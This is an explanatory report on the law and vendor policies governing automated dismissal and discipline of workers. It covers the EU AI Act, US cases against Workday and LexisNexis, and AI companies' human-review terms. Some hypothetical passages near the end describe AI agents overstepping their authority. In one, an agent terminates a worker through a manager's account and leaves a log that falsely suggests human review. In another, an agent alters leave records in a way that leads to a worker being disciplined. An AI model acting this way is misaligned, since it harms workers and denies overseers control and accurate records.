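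The EU's AI Act will cover some of this software. It treats AI systems as high-risk when employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or to evaluate performance. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell workers before using the system on them. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 European business leaders and found that 94% already used AI in human resources or employment law.

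The AI Act requires that a person be *able* to intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person to decide. Arrangement E could satisfy the oversight duty if a competent manager watched the system and could reverse its dismissals. The lawmakers demanded more for remote biometric identification, where the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they set no such condition for dismissals.

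The Act also applies only to AI, and its definition excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. It probably doesn't cover Amazon's rule in Baltimore, which triggered a termination notice after six warnings in a year. It would cover a machine-learning model that calculated the warehouse worker's 82, but a fixed rule such as "three weeks below 85" would not be AI on its own.

In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission for stronger protection against algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Parliament can't propose laws itself, and Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out that the resolution doesn't bind employers. The Commission has included the subject in a planned Quality Jobs Act, on which it consulted unions and employers until 28 September 2026. At the end of November, Commission vice-president Roxana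 Mînzatu hoped to adopt the proposal in early December.

Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reported that the options under discussion included rules to make automated decisions transparent and put them under human supervision. In August the Commission hadn't yet decided whether to add an explicit right to contest automated decisions, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*. The Socialists and Democrats in the Parliament want more, and insist in S&D Group's *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs* that algorithms must not decide who loses a job. If the final law requires only supervision, ordinary employees will have a weaker guarantee than delivery riders, because a supervisor can let a dismissal through without considering it.

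### Employers' objections

Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive. Their lawyers seem most worried about the presumption that a platform worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* warns of a wave of claims from people who say platforms misclassified them as self-employed, and of uncertainty over which businesses count as platforms. The rule about human decisions is easier to defend here, because it also applies to the self-employed and a platform can follow it without settling anyone's status.

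Cost is a more direct objection to the rule, but it depends on how many accounts a platform wants to close, not how many orders it handles. If a company with Foodinho's 19,000 riders flagged 2% of them each month, it would have 380 files to review. At half an hour each, that is 190 hours of work, or a little more than one full-time employee. Uber's own figure of 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021 suggests that review would have been cheap there too. The cost rises if a platform issues thousands of short suspensions, but those are also the cases in which riders lose income without human review.

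Requiring a human decision is harder to justify when a platform must act quickly. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has attacked her, the platform needs to stop him from taking another fare, but Article 10(5), which requires a human to make the decision to suspend him, has no exception for emergencies. The platform can keep someone on duty to suspend him on the available evidence and investigate in the morning, since the rule doesn't require a full inquiry first. This works less well for routine identity checks. The directive's preamble calls reliable checks essential because some people rent out their accounts, but an app that locks a rider out when her selfie doesn't match is arguably restricting her account with no human involved.

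Employers may also fear that rules on algorithms will undo the software's productivity gains. *Social Europe* cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved those gains and improved the quality of jobs. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only three firms and concerns consultation rather than having a manager decide each dismissal.

According to the directive's preamble, platforms have the same duties whether they run the system themselves or an outside provider runs it. A platform that buys its scoring software therefore can't use the excuse that it is unable to explain or correct a product it didn't build. *Social Europe* calls for the Quality Jobs Act to hold all employers responsible for their vendors' software in the same way.

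## When the vendor is treated as the decision-maker: Workday and the background-check companies

In the United States, some people have sued the vendor instead of the employer. Most were rejected job applicants, not dismissed employees, but the reasoning in their cases also covers employees. The judge in the best-known case relied on a 1984 appeal ruling that treats an outside company as an employer if it has taken over rights "such as hiring or firing" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). The federal statute on background checks protects "any current or prospective employee", and one cashier relied on it after she applied for a promotion and her employer dismissed her.

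### Derek Mobley's applications through Workday

Workday sells human resources software, which many large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning and that others came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

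The 1:30 email doesn't prove that the rejection was automated, because an employer could have rejected him on Friday afternoon and scheduled the message. A rejection within minutes of applying is better evidence that nobody read his application. It still doesn't show that Workday, rather than the employer, made the decision, since the employer might have ruled out anyone without a certain licence, and any software could apply that rule in a second.

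Judge Rita Lin addressed this difference in July 2024. She had dismissed the first version of the complaint that January because Mobley hadn't alleged enough to support his claim that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal discrimination law, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. His next version added the theories that Workday was the employers' agent or an indirect employer.

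The employment-agency theory failed a second time, even though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting it. An employment agency procures workers for employers, and Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Workday recruited or solicited candidates.

The agent theory survived because Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. The National Law Review quotes her as saying that the software was allegedly "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

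If a warehouse sets its software to reject anyone without a forklift licence, the software only applies the employer's criterion, and the vendor has a good argument that it decided nothing. That argument is much weaker if the software ranks applicants by how closely they resemble past employees who did well and recommends the top fifth, because nobody at the warehouse chose which resemblances count.

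The warehouse worker who scored 82 falls between these examples. Her employer chose the cutoff of 85, but the vendor may have written the formula that turned her scanner log into 82. Deciding how many points to deduct for a 15-minute gap requires judgment, while comparing 82 with 85 is rote.

In May 2025, Lin granted preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action, which allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to invite other people to join. The group consists of people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. Certification at this stage means that their claims look similar enough to handle together, but is little indication of whether they are right.

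The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims to proceed under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law, and dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds. The disability claim concerns "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, which illness can cause.

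Workday had argued that California law shouldn't apply when, for example, a Texan applies to a Texas employer for a job in Texas. Lin disagreed, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, because the plaintiffs alleged that the screening, scoring and rejections themselves originated in Workday's California operations. Where the decision happened therefore depends partly on who made it. If the Texas employer made it, as Workday's account implies, California's connection to the rejection is much weaker.

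Workday's defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", that customers keep full control, and that the software looks only at job qualifications. Nobody has yet tested this defence at trial.

Customers could have full control and still delegate the decision to the software. If 500 people apply and a recruiter opens only the 50 files that the software recommends, she has made a decision about only those 50 people, even though she was free to open the other 450 files. If she often reads low-ranked files and advances some of those applicants, Workday's description fits much better. How customers used the tools should therefore matter more than what the settings allowed.

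### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires before an adverse action

Despite its name, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers background checks for jobs. It defines an adverse action in employment as "a denial of employment or any other decision for employment purposes" that adversely affects a current or prospective employee. DuBois (2012), in *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc*, quotes this definition and the duties that go with it. The sequence is:

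1. With the person's written permission, the employer obtains a report from a *consumer reporting agency*, a company that supplies information about people for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance or jobs.
2. Before taking an adverse action based even partly on the report, whoever intends to take it gives the person a copy and a written description of her rights.
3. She has time to dispute the report or explain it.
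4. The adverse action follows, if it still seems justified, with a notice that it has happened.

The third step serves no purpose if the two letters arrive together. A screening company mailed a Walmart applicant his first letter on 1 September 2005 and his rejection on 6 September, and both arrived on the 7th. After he sued, a consent order required the company to wait at least five business days between the two mailings.

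The Act has large gaps for people who already have jobs. It wouldn't cover the warehouse worker's 82 if her employer calculated it from its own scanner logs, because no consumer reporting agency would be involved. It also exempts many reports that an employer obtains while investigating suspected misconduct, which are probably among the most likely to end in dismissal. Wells Fargo argued that its routine background checks fell within a related exemption for investigating compliance with the law. Payne (2015) rejected this argument in *Manuel v. Wells Fargo Bank, National Ass'n*, because ordering a standard check and reading it isn't an investigation.

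### Goode v. LexisNexis

LexisNexis ran a database called Esteem, in which retailers shared reports of theft by their employees. When a retailer asked about someone, LexisNexis looked for a matching report and graded the person on a scale it had agreed on with that retailer. It classed anyone below a threshold as "noncompetitive". It then sent the result to the retailer and the first letter to the person, followed several days later by the final one. Both letters were on the retailer's letterhead.

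Keesha Goode applied to Family Dollar in 2009 and received a letter about an alleged theft at her previous employer. She replied that that employer had accused her of not reporting a colleague who stole, and that she had stolen nothing. LexisNexis wrote back that it had reinvestigated and that the report was accurate.

Victoria Goodman had worked as a cashier at Rite Aid for three years when she applied for a promotion. Rite Aid looked her up in Esteem, which held a report from an earlier employer, and dismissed her on 30 November 2009. LexisNexis sent the first letter two days later. Her signed admission, which LexisNexis left out of the reports it sent to retailers, contained the sentence "I really thought I bought the fan". She got her job back after filing a union grievance.

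Both women claimed that LexisNexis had taken an adverse action when it graded them, before it sent any letter. In March 2012 DuBois, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, denied LexisNexis's request to dismiss the claim. He took the women's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

He first considered whether a grade could be an adverse action. The words "any other decision" are broad, and another court had already applied them to a staffing agency that passed a damaging report to an employer, even though the agency did not make the final hiring decision. LexisNexis had gone further than the agency, because it also graded the women.

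LexisNexis relied on a case about IBM to argue that the grade came too early to count as an adverse action. IBM's human resources staff met on 11 October 1999 and decided to withdraw a job offer. They sent the applicant his first letter on the 13th, considered his explanation, and withdrew the offer on the 18th. The court held that the decision on the 11th wasn't an adverse action, because he still had a real chance to change the result. DuBois thought the retailers' process was different, because they allegedly did no analysis of their own after LexisNexis graded someone, so the grade took effect at once.

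LexisNexis also argued that only an employer could be liable. DuBois disagreed, because the duty applies to any "person" who intends to take an adverse action, and the Act's definition of a person includes companies. LexisNexis's best comparison was with Freddie Mac, the mortgage company, which had labelled a loan application "caution". A court had found Freddie Mac not liable, partly because it expected a lender with its own authority to weigh the label, whereas in *Goode* nobody had allegedly weighed the grade.

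DuBois held that LexisNexis's reading of the Act wasn't unreasonable enough to make a violation over the grades wilful, though he called it "a close case". On that claim, the women could therefore seek only their actual losses and legal costs, not punitive damages. But he let them claim that LexisNexis had wilfully withheld the signed admissions, which were the only evidence behind the reports.

### When a code becomes final

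Later judges disagreed about when a grade becomes an adverse action. The main rulings concerned employers, so they didn't settle whether a screening company can itself take an adverse action.

At Wells Fargo, the bank's own staff read each report and entered a code if the person was ineligible. The code prompted the screening company, First Advantage, to send the first letter. If the person didn't object within five business days, First Advantage's system sent the second. Payne thought a jury could reasonably decide either way. The first letter described the decision as pending, and Wells Fargo was willing to look into disputes. But if someone didn't dispute the report, Wells Fargo did nothing more after entering the code.

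A year later, in *Costa v. Family Dollar Stores of Virginia, Inc.*, another judge in the same Virginia court, Gibney, ruled for Family Dollar without a trial. Family Dollar had dismissed or declined to hire the three people in the case. First Advantage coded people "not recommended" using criteria that Family Dollar supplied, according to Certiphi's *Court rules automatic scoring of background check does not constitute adverse action*. Gibney held that the code was an internal step showing an intention to act, and that the adverse action came later, when Family Dollar withdrew an offer or ended someone's employment.

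A Pennsylvania court had reached a similar result in a case against Genesis, a health care company. According to LexBlog's *Court finds employer did not violate FCRA through use of background report* (2015), Genesis graded an applicant as unqualified, sent her the notice and heard her explanation, but stood by its decision. The court treated the grade as only the formation of an intent.

In *Branch v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused to rule for the insurer GEICO without a trial, though GEICO seemed to have a strong case of the same kind. GEICO gave people seven business days to correct a report and told its staff not to withdraw an offer before then. The court noted that GEICO had failed 426 applicants over their criminal histories and later changed 96 of those grades to "Pass". But Tiffanie Branch, whose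 report wrongly listed a felony, said a GEICO employee phoned her on the day of the grade and told her the offer was gone. If so, GEICO had already decided, whatever its procedure required.

GEICO's figures aren't directly comparable with Family Dollar's, because GEICO reversed about 23% of *all* its failing grades, while Family Dollar changed 35% of the codes that people *disputed*. Family Dollar may not have reconsidered the codes of people who didn't object.

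For these people, the sequence works like arrangement D, except that the worker, rather than the manager, has to object. The Act gives her a valuable chance to respond before she loses the job, but under *Costa*, if she stays silent, an employer can comply without having anyone consider her case.

An applicant with a plausible claim about when an employer made its decision may still lose. In a case about Rite Aid, a federal court warned in 2014 that an employer that has already made a decision can't call it "final" on some later date. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District court rejects technical adverse action claim* (2018) reports that the same court dismissed the case in December 2017. The applicant had enough opportunity to dispute her report, so she couldn't show that the notice she complained about had injured her.

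### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They allege that Eightfold gave applicants a hidden score from 0 to 5 for their "likelihood of success", according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI hiring tools and consumer reports*. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) adds that the company allegedly collected data from social media and other online sources. The applicants say these scores and profiles are consumer reports, so they should have had a chance to see and correct them.

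The case has moved from a California state court to federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, based on information that applicants themselves provide, and isn't a consumer reporting agency. No ruling on the request has been reported.

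The dispute resembles the European one over whether a vendor is a controller, like the credit agency Schufa, or only processes data for its customer. Eightfold's description is persuasive if it only ranks the résumés that one employer receives, but if it builds profiles from outside sources and sells the results to many employers, it looks more like LexisNexis with Esteem.

### Who sets the threshold, reverses the code and sends the notice

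In all four of the cases below, the screening company sent the letters.

| Case | Who graded the person | What happened after a dispute | Was the grade an adverse action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis (2012) | The vendor, on a scale agreed with the retailer | Allegedly, the retailer reviewed nothing | Yes, if the allegations were true |
| Wells Fargo (2015) | The employer's staff | The employer was willing to investigate | A jury could find that it was |
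| Family Dollar (2016) | The vendor, on the employer's criteria | The employer reviewed the code | No |
| GEICO (2017) | The employer's staff | The employer's staff changed the grade if the applicant corrected the report | A jury could find that it was in Branch's case |

A vendor can more easily answer a claim like Mobley's if it lets the employer set the threshold, because its software then looks more like a tool that applies the employer's criteria by rote. This doesn't necessarily help under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. LexisNexis graded people on a rubric that retailers had set or agreed to, and DuBois still held that LexisNexis could have taken the adverse action.

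Who can reverse the code seems to matter more under that Act. LexisNexis and First Advantage both graded people on an employer's criteria, but Family Dollar reviewed disputed codes and often changed them. A vendor that gives managers a button for reversing a code therefore also needs to ensure that the worker's objection reaches a manager who can use it, and that the dismissal waits until the manager has considered the objection. GEICO's applicants also sent their disputes to the screening company, but GEICO required its own staff to check that company's system throughout the seven days.

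A vendor isn't responsible merely because it sends the notices, but the arrangement can mean that a notice comes after the employer has already acted. Goodman lost her job before her first letter because LexisNexis controlled the letters and Rite Aid controlled her employment. In the warehouse, a safer product would keep the worker's badge active until the dispute period had ended and a manager had recorded a decision. It still couldn't stop a supervisor from telling her on the first day that she was finished, as Branch says GEICO did.

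### Liability for a recommendation

A vendor can avoid being treated as the decision-maker if its software only recommends and someone with real authority weighs the output, as with Freddie Mac's "caution" label. But a court held that the staffing agency took an adverse action by forwarding a report, even though it had no final say over hiring. In Mobley's case, the collective consists of people denied a *recommendation*, regardless of what a recruiter did afterwards.

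Recommendations can harm one group more than another even if the person reviewing them is careful and fair. Suppose a warehouse has 200 workers over 40 and 200 younger ones, with equally good records. A vendor's tool recommends dismissing 40 of the older workers and 20 of the younger ones. A manager reads all 60 files and finds good reasons to keep half of the flagged workers in each group, so she dismisses 20 older workers and 10 younger ones.

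A person decided every case, yet the older workers were twice as likely to lose their jobs. The manager couldn't correct this by reading the 60 files more closely, because she never saw the younger workers the tool had missed. Some of those younger workers may have had the same records as the older workers she dismissed.

This wouldn't automatically make the vendor liable. The workers would have to show that the employer had delegated part of the decision to the vendor, and the vendor could try to justify the criteria as necessary for the job. Thorough review would help the vendor argue that the employer had kept the decision. A contract term requiring customers to have a person decide might help too, but probably not if customers ignored it. LexisNexis's letters included a disclaimer that it "did not participate in any employment decision", but DuBois let the claim against it go ahead.

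## What vendors refuse to let their software do, and the reasons they give

Several large AI companies already have a contract term of this kind. It usually appears in a *usage policy*, which sets out what customers may do with a product, and it forbids them to automate important decisions about people without human involvement. A contract is one of four ways a vendor can try to keep its software from dismissing people:

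- The contract forbids it. The software could send the letter by itself, but the customer has agreed not to let it.
- The vendor hasn't built the feature. The product might rank workers, for example, but have no function for dismissing them.
- The product declines the request. A manager asks an AI assistant to rate a worker and gets a refusal.
- The default setting requires approval. The software prepares the dismissal and holds it for a manager, unless an administrator changes the setting.

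An employer determined to automatically dismiss the worker who scored 82 could get around all four restrictions, with different amounts of effort. It could break the contract without changing anything in the software. If the feature is missing, a programmer could write a short script that reads the ranking and emails the letters. If one assistant refuses to rate her, the manager could paste the same records into another. If human approval is only a default setting, an administrator may just have to untick a box.

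A missing feature isn't necessarily a refusal either. The monitoring software WorkTime ranks office workers and does nothing further with the ranking, but its maker may have seen no demand for anything more.

### OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed employment among those areas. The policies still used the word "decisions" on 26 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

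OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits automating high-stakes "actions" without human review. These include "decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights or other important interests. OpenAI announced this version on 21 October, and it took effect on 20 November. OpenAI calls the change a clarification and doesn't explain what prompted it.

Suppose the staff handbook requires dismissal after three weeks of scores below 85, and the employer uses an *agent*, an AI model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The agent finds the three low scores, fills in a termination form and submits it. Under the old wording, the employer could argue that it made the decision when it wrote the handbook and that the agent only did the paperwork. The new wording restricts submitting the form, because that step ends the worker's employment.

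The change would also matter in a case like Ibrahim Diallo's, if an OpenAI model had run the routine that closed his accounts. Closing them affected him, even though nobody had decided to dismiss him.

OpenAI's earlier advice on agents, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), left the same gap. It told customers not to make "automated decisions" about employment without human involvement, but used the word "actions" only in a separate line about stock trading and other investments.

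Microsoft extended its rule from decisions to actions more than a year before OpenAI did. Its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* had barred customers from making decisions that could affect employment opportunities without appropriate human oversight. By April 2025, Microsoft's code for business customers also covered applications that "take actions".

OpenAI doesn't define "human review", so a manager who approves 200 letters in an afternoon might satisfy the policy. The policy also doesn't specify that the review must come before the action. Under arrangement E, where the software dismisses the worker at once, the employer could claim that a manager's review the next morning was enough. That reading seems strained for a dismissal but more plausible for a suspension that the manager can lift within hours. OpenAI can also grant partners exceptions case by case.

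### Anthropic's rule and an employer's internal tool

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed who its human-review requirement covers, or at least how it describes them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) required a qualified professional to review certain high-risk decisions before they became final, including "decisions made about an individual" in employment.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced what it called a clarification of its high-risk requirements. From 15 September, they would apply only to outputs that are "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions" (*Usage policy update*, 2025).

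An employer's internal dismissal tool doesn't fit well as either consumer-facing or business-to-business, because a worker isn't a consumer of her employer's personnel software and her dismissal isn't a transaction between two businesses. The requirements applied specifically to consumer-facing outputs, so the natural reading is that they excluded internal tools. For more than a year, then, Anthropic's policy probably allowed an employer to have Claude choose whom to dismiss without human review, although the law might have prohibited it.

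Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* doesn't contain that limit. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which got the date from the document. The policy now applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation". In employment, this includes evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour, "including through disciplining, suspending, or terminating a worker".

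Anthropic's rules cover an internal dismissal tool if Claude makes the recommendation. Before the employer acts on the recommendation, a person with training or experience in judging such output must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The employer must also tell the worker that it used AI. These conditions come close to requiring a human decision-maker, although Anthropic doesn't specify how much time the reviewer must have.

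The employer would break this rule under arrangement D whenever the 24 hours ran out before anyone had opened the file, and would break it every time under E.

However, the requirements don't apply when Claude is only "carrying out a decision a person has already made" or applying a fixed rule without exercising judgment about the individual. If ordinary software calculates the 82, the handbook sets the threshold, and Claude checks three numbers and sends the letter, Anthropic's policy doesn't require a review, even though no one has considered the worker's case. If the employer adds "unless there is a good reason for the low scores", Claude has to judge what counts as a good reason, so the requirements apply again.

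It seems odd that the harsher instruction needs less human review than the more considerate one. The exclusion makes sense if Anthropic is mainly worried about its model's bad judgment, since a fixed rule contains only the employer's judgment, but less sense if the aim is to have someone consider each worker before she loses her job. OpenAI's new wording does require human review of the harsher instruction, because sending the letter materially affects the worker regardless of who wrote the rule.

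Anthropic's policy also excludes internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. Claude could condense a year of records into one page that mentions three complaints and omits two commendations. If the manager then makes the dismissal decision herself, she uses information that Claude selected, and the policy doesn't require anyone to check the page against the records.

### Google's and Salesforce's terms

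Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" and gives employment as an example. An older version listed automated decisions in employment among the prohibited uses without mentioning supervision, which, read literally, banned them completely. But Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies, so Google apparently never meant to prohibit decisions in which a person took part.

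Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is more demanding in one respect. Its August 2025 policy lets customers use its AI in decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" only if a human makes the final decision and considers factors besides the software's recommendation (Salesforce, 2025). A manager who reads the recommendation carefully, agrees with it and looks at nothing else would break the policy.

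| Company | What the policy restricts | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Actions that materially affect a person, in areas including employment | Review them |
| Anthropic | AI recommendations about a worker, except under a fixed rule | Review them meaningfully before the employer acts, with authority to change them |
| Google | Decisions that materially harm individual rights | Supervise |
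| Microsoft | Decisions or actions that may affect employment opportunities | Provide "appropriate" oversight |
| Salesforce | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make the final decision and consider other factors |

The differences between these policies matter most under arrangement D. Suppose 100 dismissal letters will go out within a day and the manager has time to read 30. Sending the other 70 unread would clearly break Salesforce's rule, and also Anthropic's if Claude recommended the dismissals. It would probably break OpenAI's too, since nobody reviewed those letters. Under Google's policy, the employer could argue that the manager supervised all 100, because he was watching the queue and could have stopped any of them. Microsoft's policy uses the word "appropriate", so it is unclear whether sending the 70 would break it.

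### Copilot's limits on judging colleagues

Microsoft has also let administrators make Copilot, its AI assistant, decline requests to judge people. Copilot can summarise meetings held in Teams, the company's video-call software. It could also infer participants' emotions and evaluate them from what they had said. *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024), an article on the Office 365 IT Pros blog, noted that many people would consider this too much like surveillance. At the time, administrators could name a group of users whose requests for such evaluations Copilot would decline.

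In March 2026, Microsoft extended the block to everyone. If a manager asks which participant made the most positive contribution to a meeting, Copilot now declines to comment. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026), Microsoft linked the change to its responsible AI principles, which it interpreted as requiring it to block output about workers' performance and emotions.

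This is a real refusal, and a manager can't turn it off. But it applies to a meeting assistant, and a manager doesn't need one to dismiss someone. A manager could still ask for a summary of what each person had agreed to do, compare it with last month's, and judge them from that.

For Copilot in general, Microsoft relies mostly on advice. It tells customers, in a list of limitations in its product documentation, to avoid uses that could have a "consequential impact" on someone's access to employment or the terms of it. An employer that pastes personnel files into Copilot and asks for a layoff list would be ignoring this advice, and may also be breaking Microsoft's code of conduct if nobody oversees the result. But the documentation doesn't indicate that Copilot would decline the request.

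### Where "refuse" overstates the practice

None of the five companies forbids customers to use AI in dismissing people, but they restrict automating the process without a person. Under arrangement C, where Claude or ChatGPT can draft the letter and recommend sending it, an employer can comply with all five policies if a manager examines the case properly before signing. Salesforce goes further for payday lending, where it prohibits automated decision-making even if a human makes the final decision, but it has no similar ban for dismissals.

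A vendor's description of its product can also sound like a refusal. In the Mobley case, Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. That describes what the company thinks its software does, but doesn't commit it to stopping an employer that rejects everyone the software ranks low. The argument also doesn't cover dismissals.

The clearest counterexamples don't require AI. A hypothetical attendance system gives a worker one point for arriving late and two for missing a shift, and sends a written warning at six points. A worker with five points arrives at 9:04 because her train broke down, and she receives the warning on her phone at 9:05. An employer could run this system on software much like Amazon's in Baltimore. If the software uses none of these five companies' AI services, their AI policies don't apply to it.

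An employer can therefore obey every AI vendor's policy and still discipline people automatically, as long as the automation is simple enough. The policies still serve a purpose, because a language model can assess a worker's attitude from her emails and recommend dismissal on grounds that nobody wrote down, whereas a fixed rule can only count what the employer has specified. But a policy that restricts only language models would not help the worker whose train was late.

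### Agents that can change personnel records

The vendors' rules are hardest to apply when an employer gives an AI agent permission to change records in its personnel system (*write access*). The agent could then start a lockout like Diallo's by changing one word in a database.

The employer can permit the agent to read the worker's file, save a draft termination, submit the termination for approval, or complete it. An agent that can only save drafts can't dismiss anyone, however badly it misreads the file or its instructions. Limiting permissions gives stronger protection than a usage policy, because the personnel system rejects the change without anyone having to notice a breach. However, the employer's administrator usually sets these permissions, so the vendor can recommend a safe setting but may not be able to enforce it.

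Microsoft requires customers who use autonomous systems to give people adequate controls to monitor the system and intervene when appropriate, especially when an action is sensitive or irreversible. This is more like a power to override the system than a duty to make each decision. But the system must also comply with the rest of Microsoft's code of conduct, which requires appropriate human oversight wherever employment opportunities are at stake. An employer can therefore rely on monitoring alone only if that counts as appropriate oversight.

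Some agents don't need a special connection to the personnel system. Microsoft offers a version of Copilot that operates a browser or desktop on a user's behalf. The company acknowledges that this can increase security and privacy risks, and recommends that administrators restrict which websites the agent can reach. If an employer didn't restrict access to its personnel site, the agent might be able to click "terminate" through a manager's account. The log could show the manager's name beside a step she never took, and an auditor could mistake that for evidence of human review.

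Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. If a manager has decided to dismiss someone and asks an agent to send the letter, close the accounts and stop the pay, the exclusion for carrying out a human decision applies. If she instead asks it to "deal with the underperformers on the night shift", she hasn't made a decision about any particular worker. The agent would have to choose whom to dismiss, and a qualified person would have to review its choices.

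A small clerical change is harder to classify. Suppose an agent sorts absence records and wrongly changes a worker's three days of approved leave to "unexcused". Overnight, a separate attendance system counts the three days, which put her over the limit, and issues a final warning. The agent didn't recommend any discipline, and the attendance system only applied a fixed rule. Anthropic's policy would cover the agent's error if sorting the absences counted as evaluating her behaviour, which is arguable. OpenAI's "other steps" might also cover it, since the change led directly to the warning. But an employer reading either policy could easily conclude that only the warning needed review.

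The simplest safeguard is to require a person to confirm any adverse action based on the record. If a manager had to confirm the final warning, she could ask the worker about the three days and find the mistake. Reviewing every change the agent makes to an absence record would catch it too, but it would take much longer and might remove the reason for having the agent.

### The reasons vendors state

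Anthropic explains its requirement most directly. It says some uses can affect a person's livelihood, legal rights or access to housing, and it wants a qualified person to remain accountable for what the customer decides. It describes the requirements as a protection for the people affected.

Vendors also cite regulation. Microsoft says it designed its code of conduct to fit emerging AI laws such as the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic cited regulatory developments among the reasons for its 2025 update. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" in Salesforce's rule closely follows the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, though the rule doesn't name the GDPR.

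Salesforce requires customers to tell people the main reasons for a decision and what part the AI played, even when a human made the decision. This avoids an odd result of Article 22, under which an employer may owe a worker less explanation if a person carries out a real review. However, a worker generally can't enforce a contract between her employer and Salesforce, so she would need some other legal right to demand the explanation Salesforce requires.

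In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft also calls AI services "fallible and probabilistic" and warns that their output may contain biases, stereotypes or unsupported claims. It doesn't give an error rate for judgments about workers. It lists this warning separately from its advice on employment and doesn't state a connection between them, though one is easy to infer.

When Salesforce published an AI policy in 2023, its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, said the rules let customers use its products "with confidence", CIO Dive reported. A company buying the software could tell its own customers that the vendor had set limits on it.

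Microsoft's experience in Germany suggests that workers' trust may be one reason for these limits. Its works council there, an elected body that represents employees, initially resisted the introduction of AI. Microsoft recalls that the council worried that Copilot might give answers that people could interpret as evaluations of individual employees. Microsoft later blocked evaluations in Teams, which would address part of this concern, but it doesn't say that the council's objection led to the block.

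### The reasons others infer

Outsiders are most likely to suspect that vendors set these limits to avoid liability. The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers that generative AI is not to blame* suggests this reading in its title. Salesforce does make customers responsible for determining whether their use of AI is safe, and Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result. If a dismissed worker sued a vendor, the vendor could cite these terms as evidence that it had never agreed to make the decision.

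This doesn't show that the stated reasons are insincere, because a rule can protect both workers and the vendor. The details of a rule can be better evidence of its purpose. Anthropic lets customers pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit on Claude's recommendation without human review, as long as the decision is wholly favourable to the person. Claude could be wrong just as often when it recommends paying a claim as when it recommends refusing one, so the exemption suggests that Anthropic cares about who a mistake would hurt, and not just how often mistakes happen.

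Employment isn't on the list of exemptions, so even a promotion needs review. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that promoting one worker often means rejecting a colleague, so it's hard to call the decision wholly favourable.

Missing context may be a reason too, though none of the five companies develops the argument in its policy. Salesforce's requirement to consider other factors makes most sense if the software's recommendation leaves something out. In the warehouse, the scanner log shows a gap of 40 minutes but not whether the scanner was broken or the worker was helping an injured colleague. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this if the employer never gave it the information, and the manager might not know either unless she asked.

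Vendors' main reason for requiring human review affects whether they would still have reason to require it as AI improves. If they require it because their models make mistakes, they could drop the requirement once the models made fewer mistakes than managers do. Liability would still be a reason to keep it, since a customer could sue over rare mistakes. And if workers object to having software judge them at all, greater accuracy might not reassure them.

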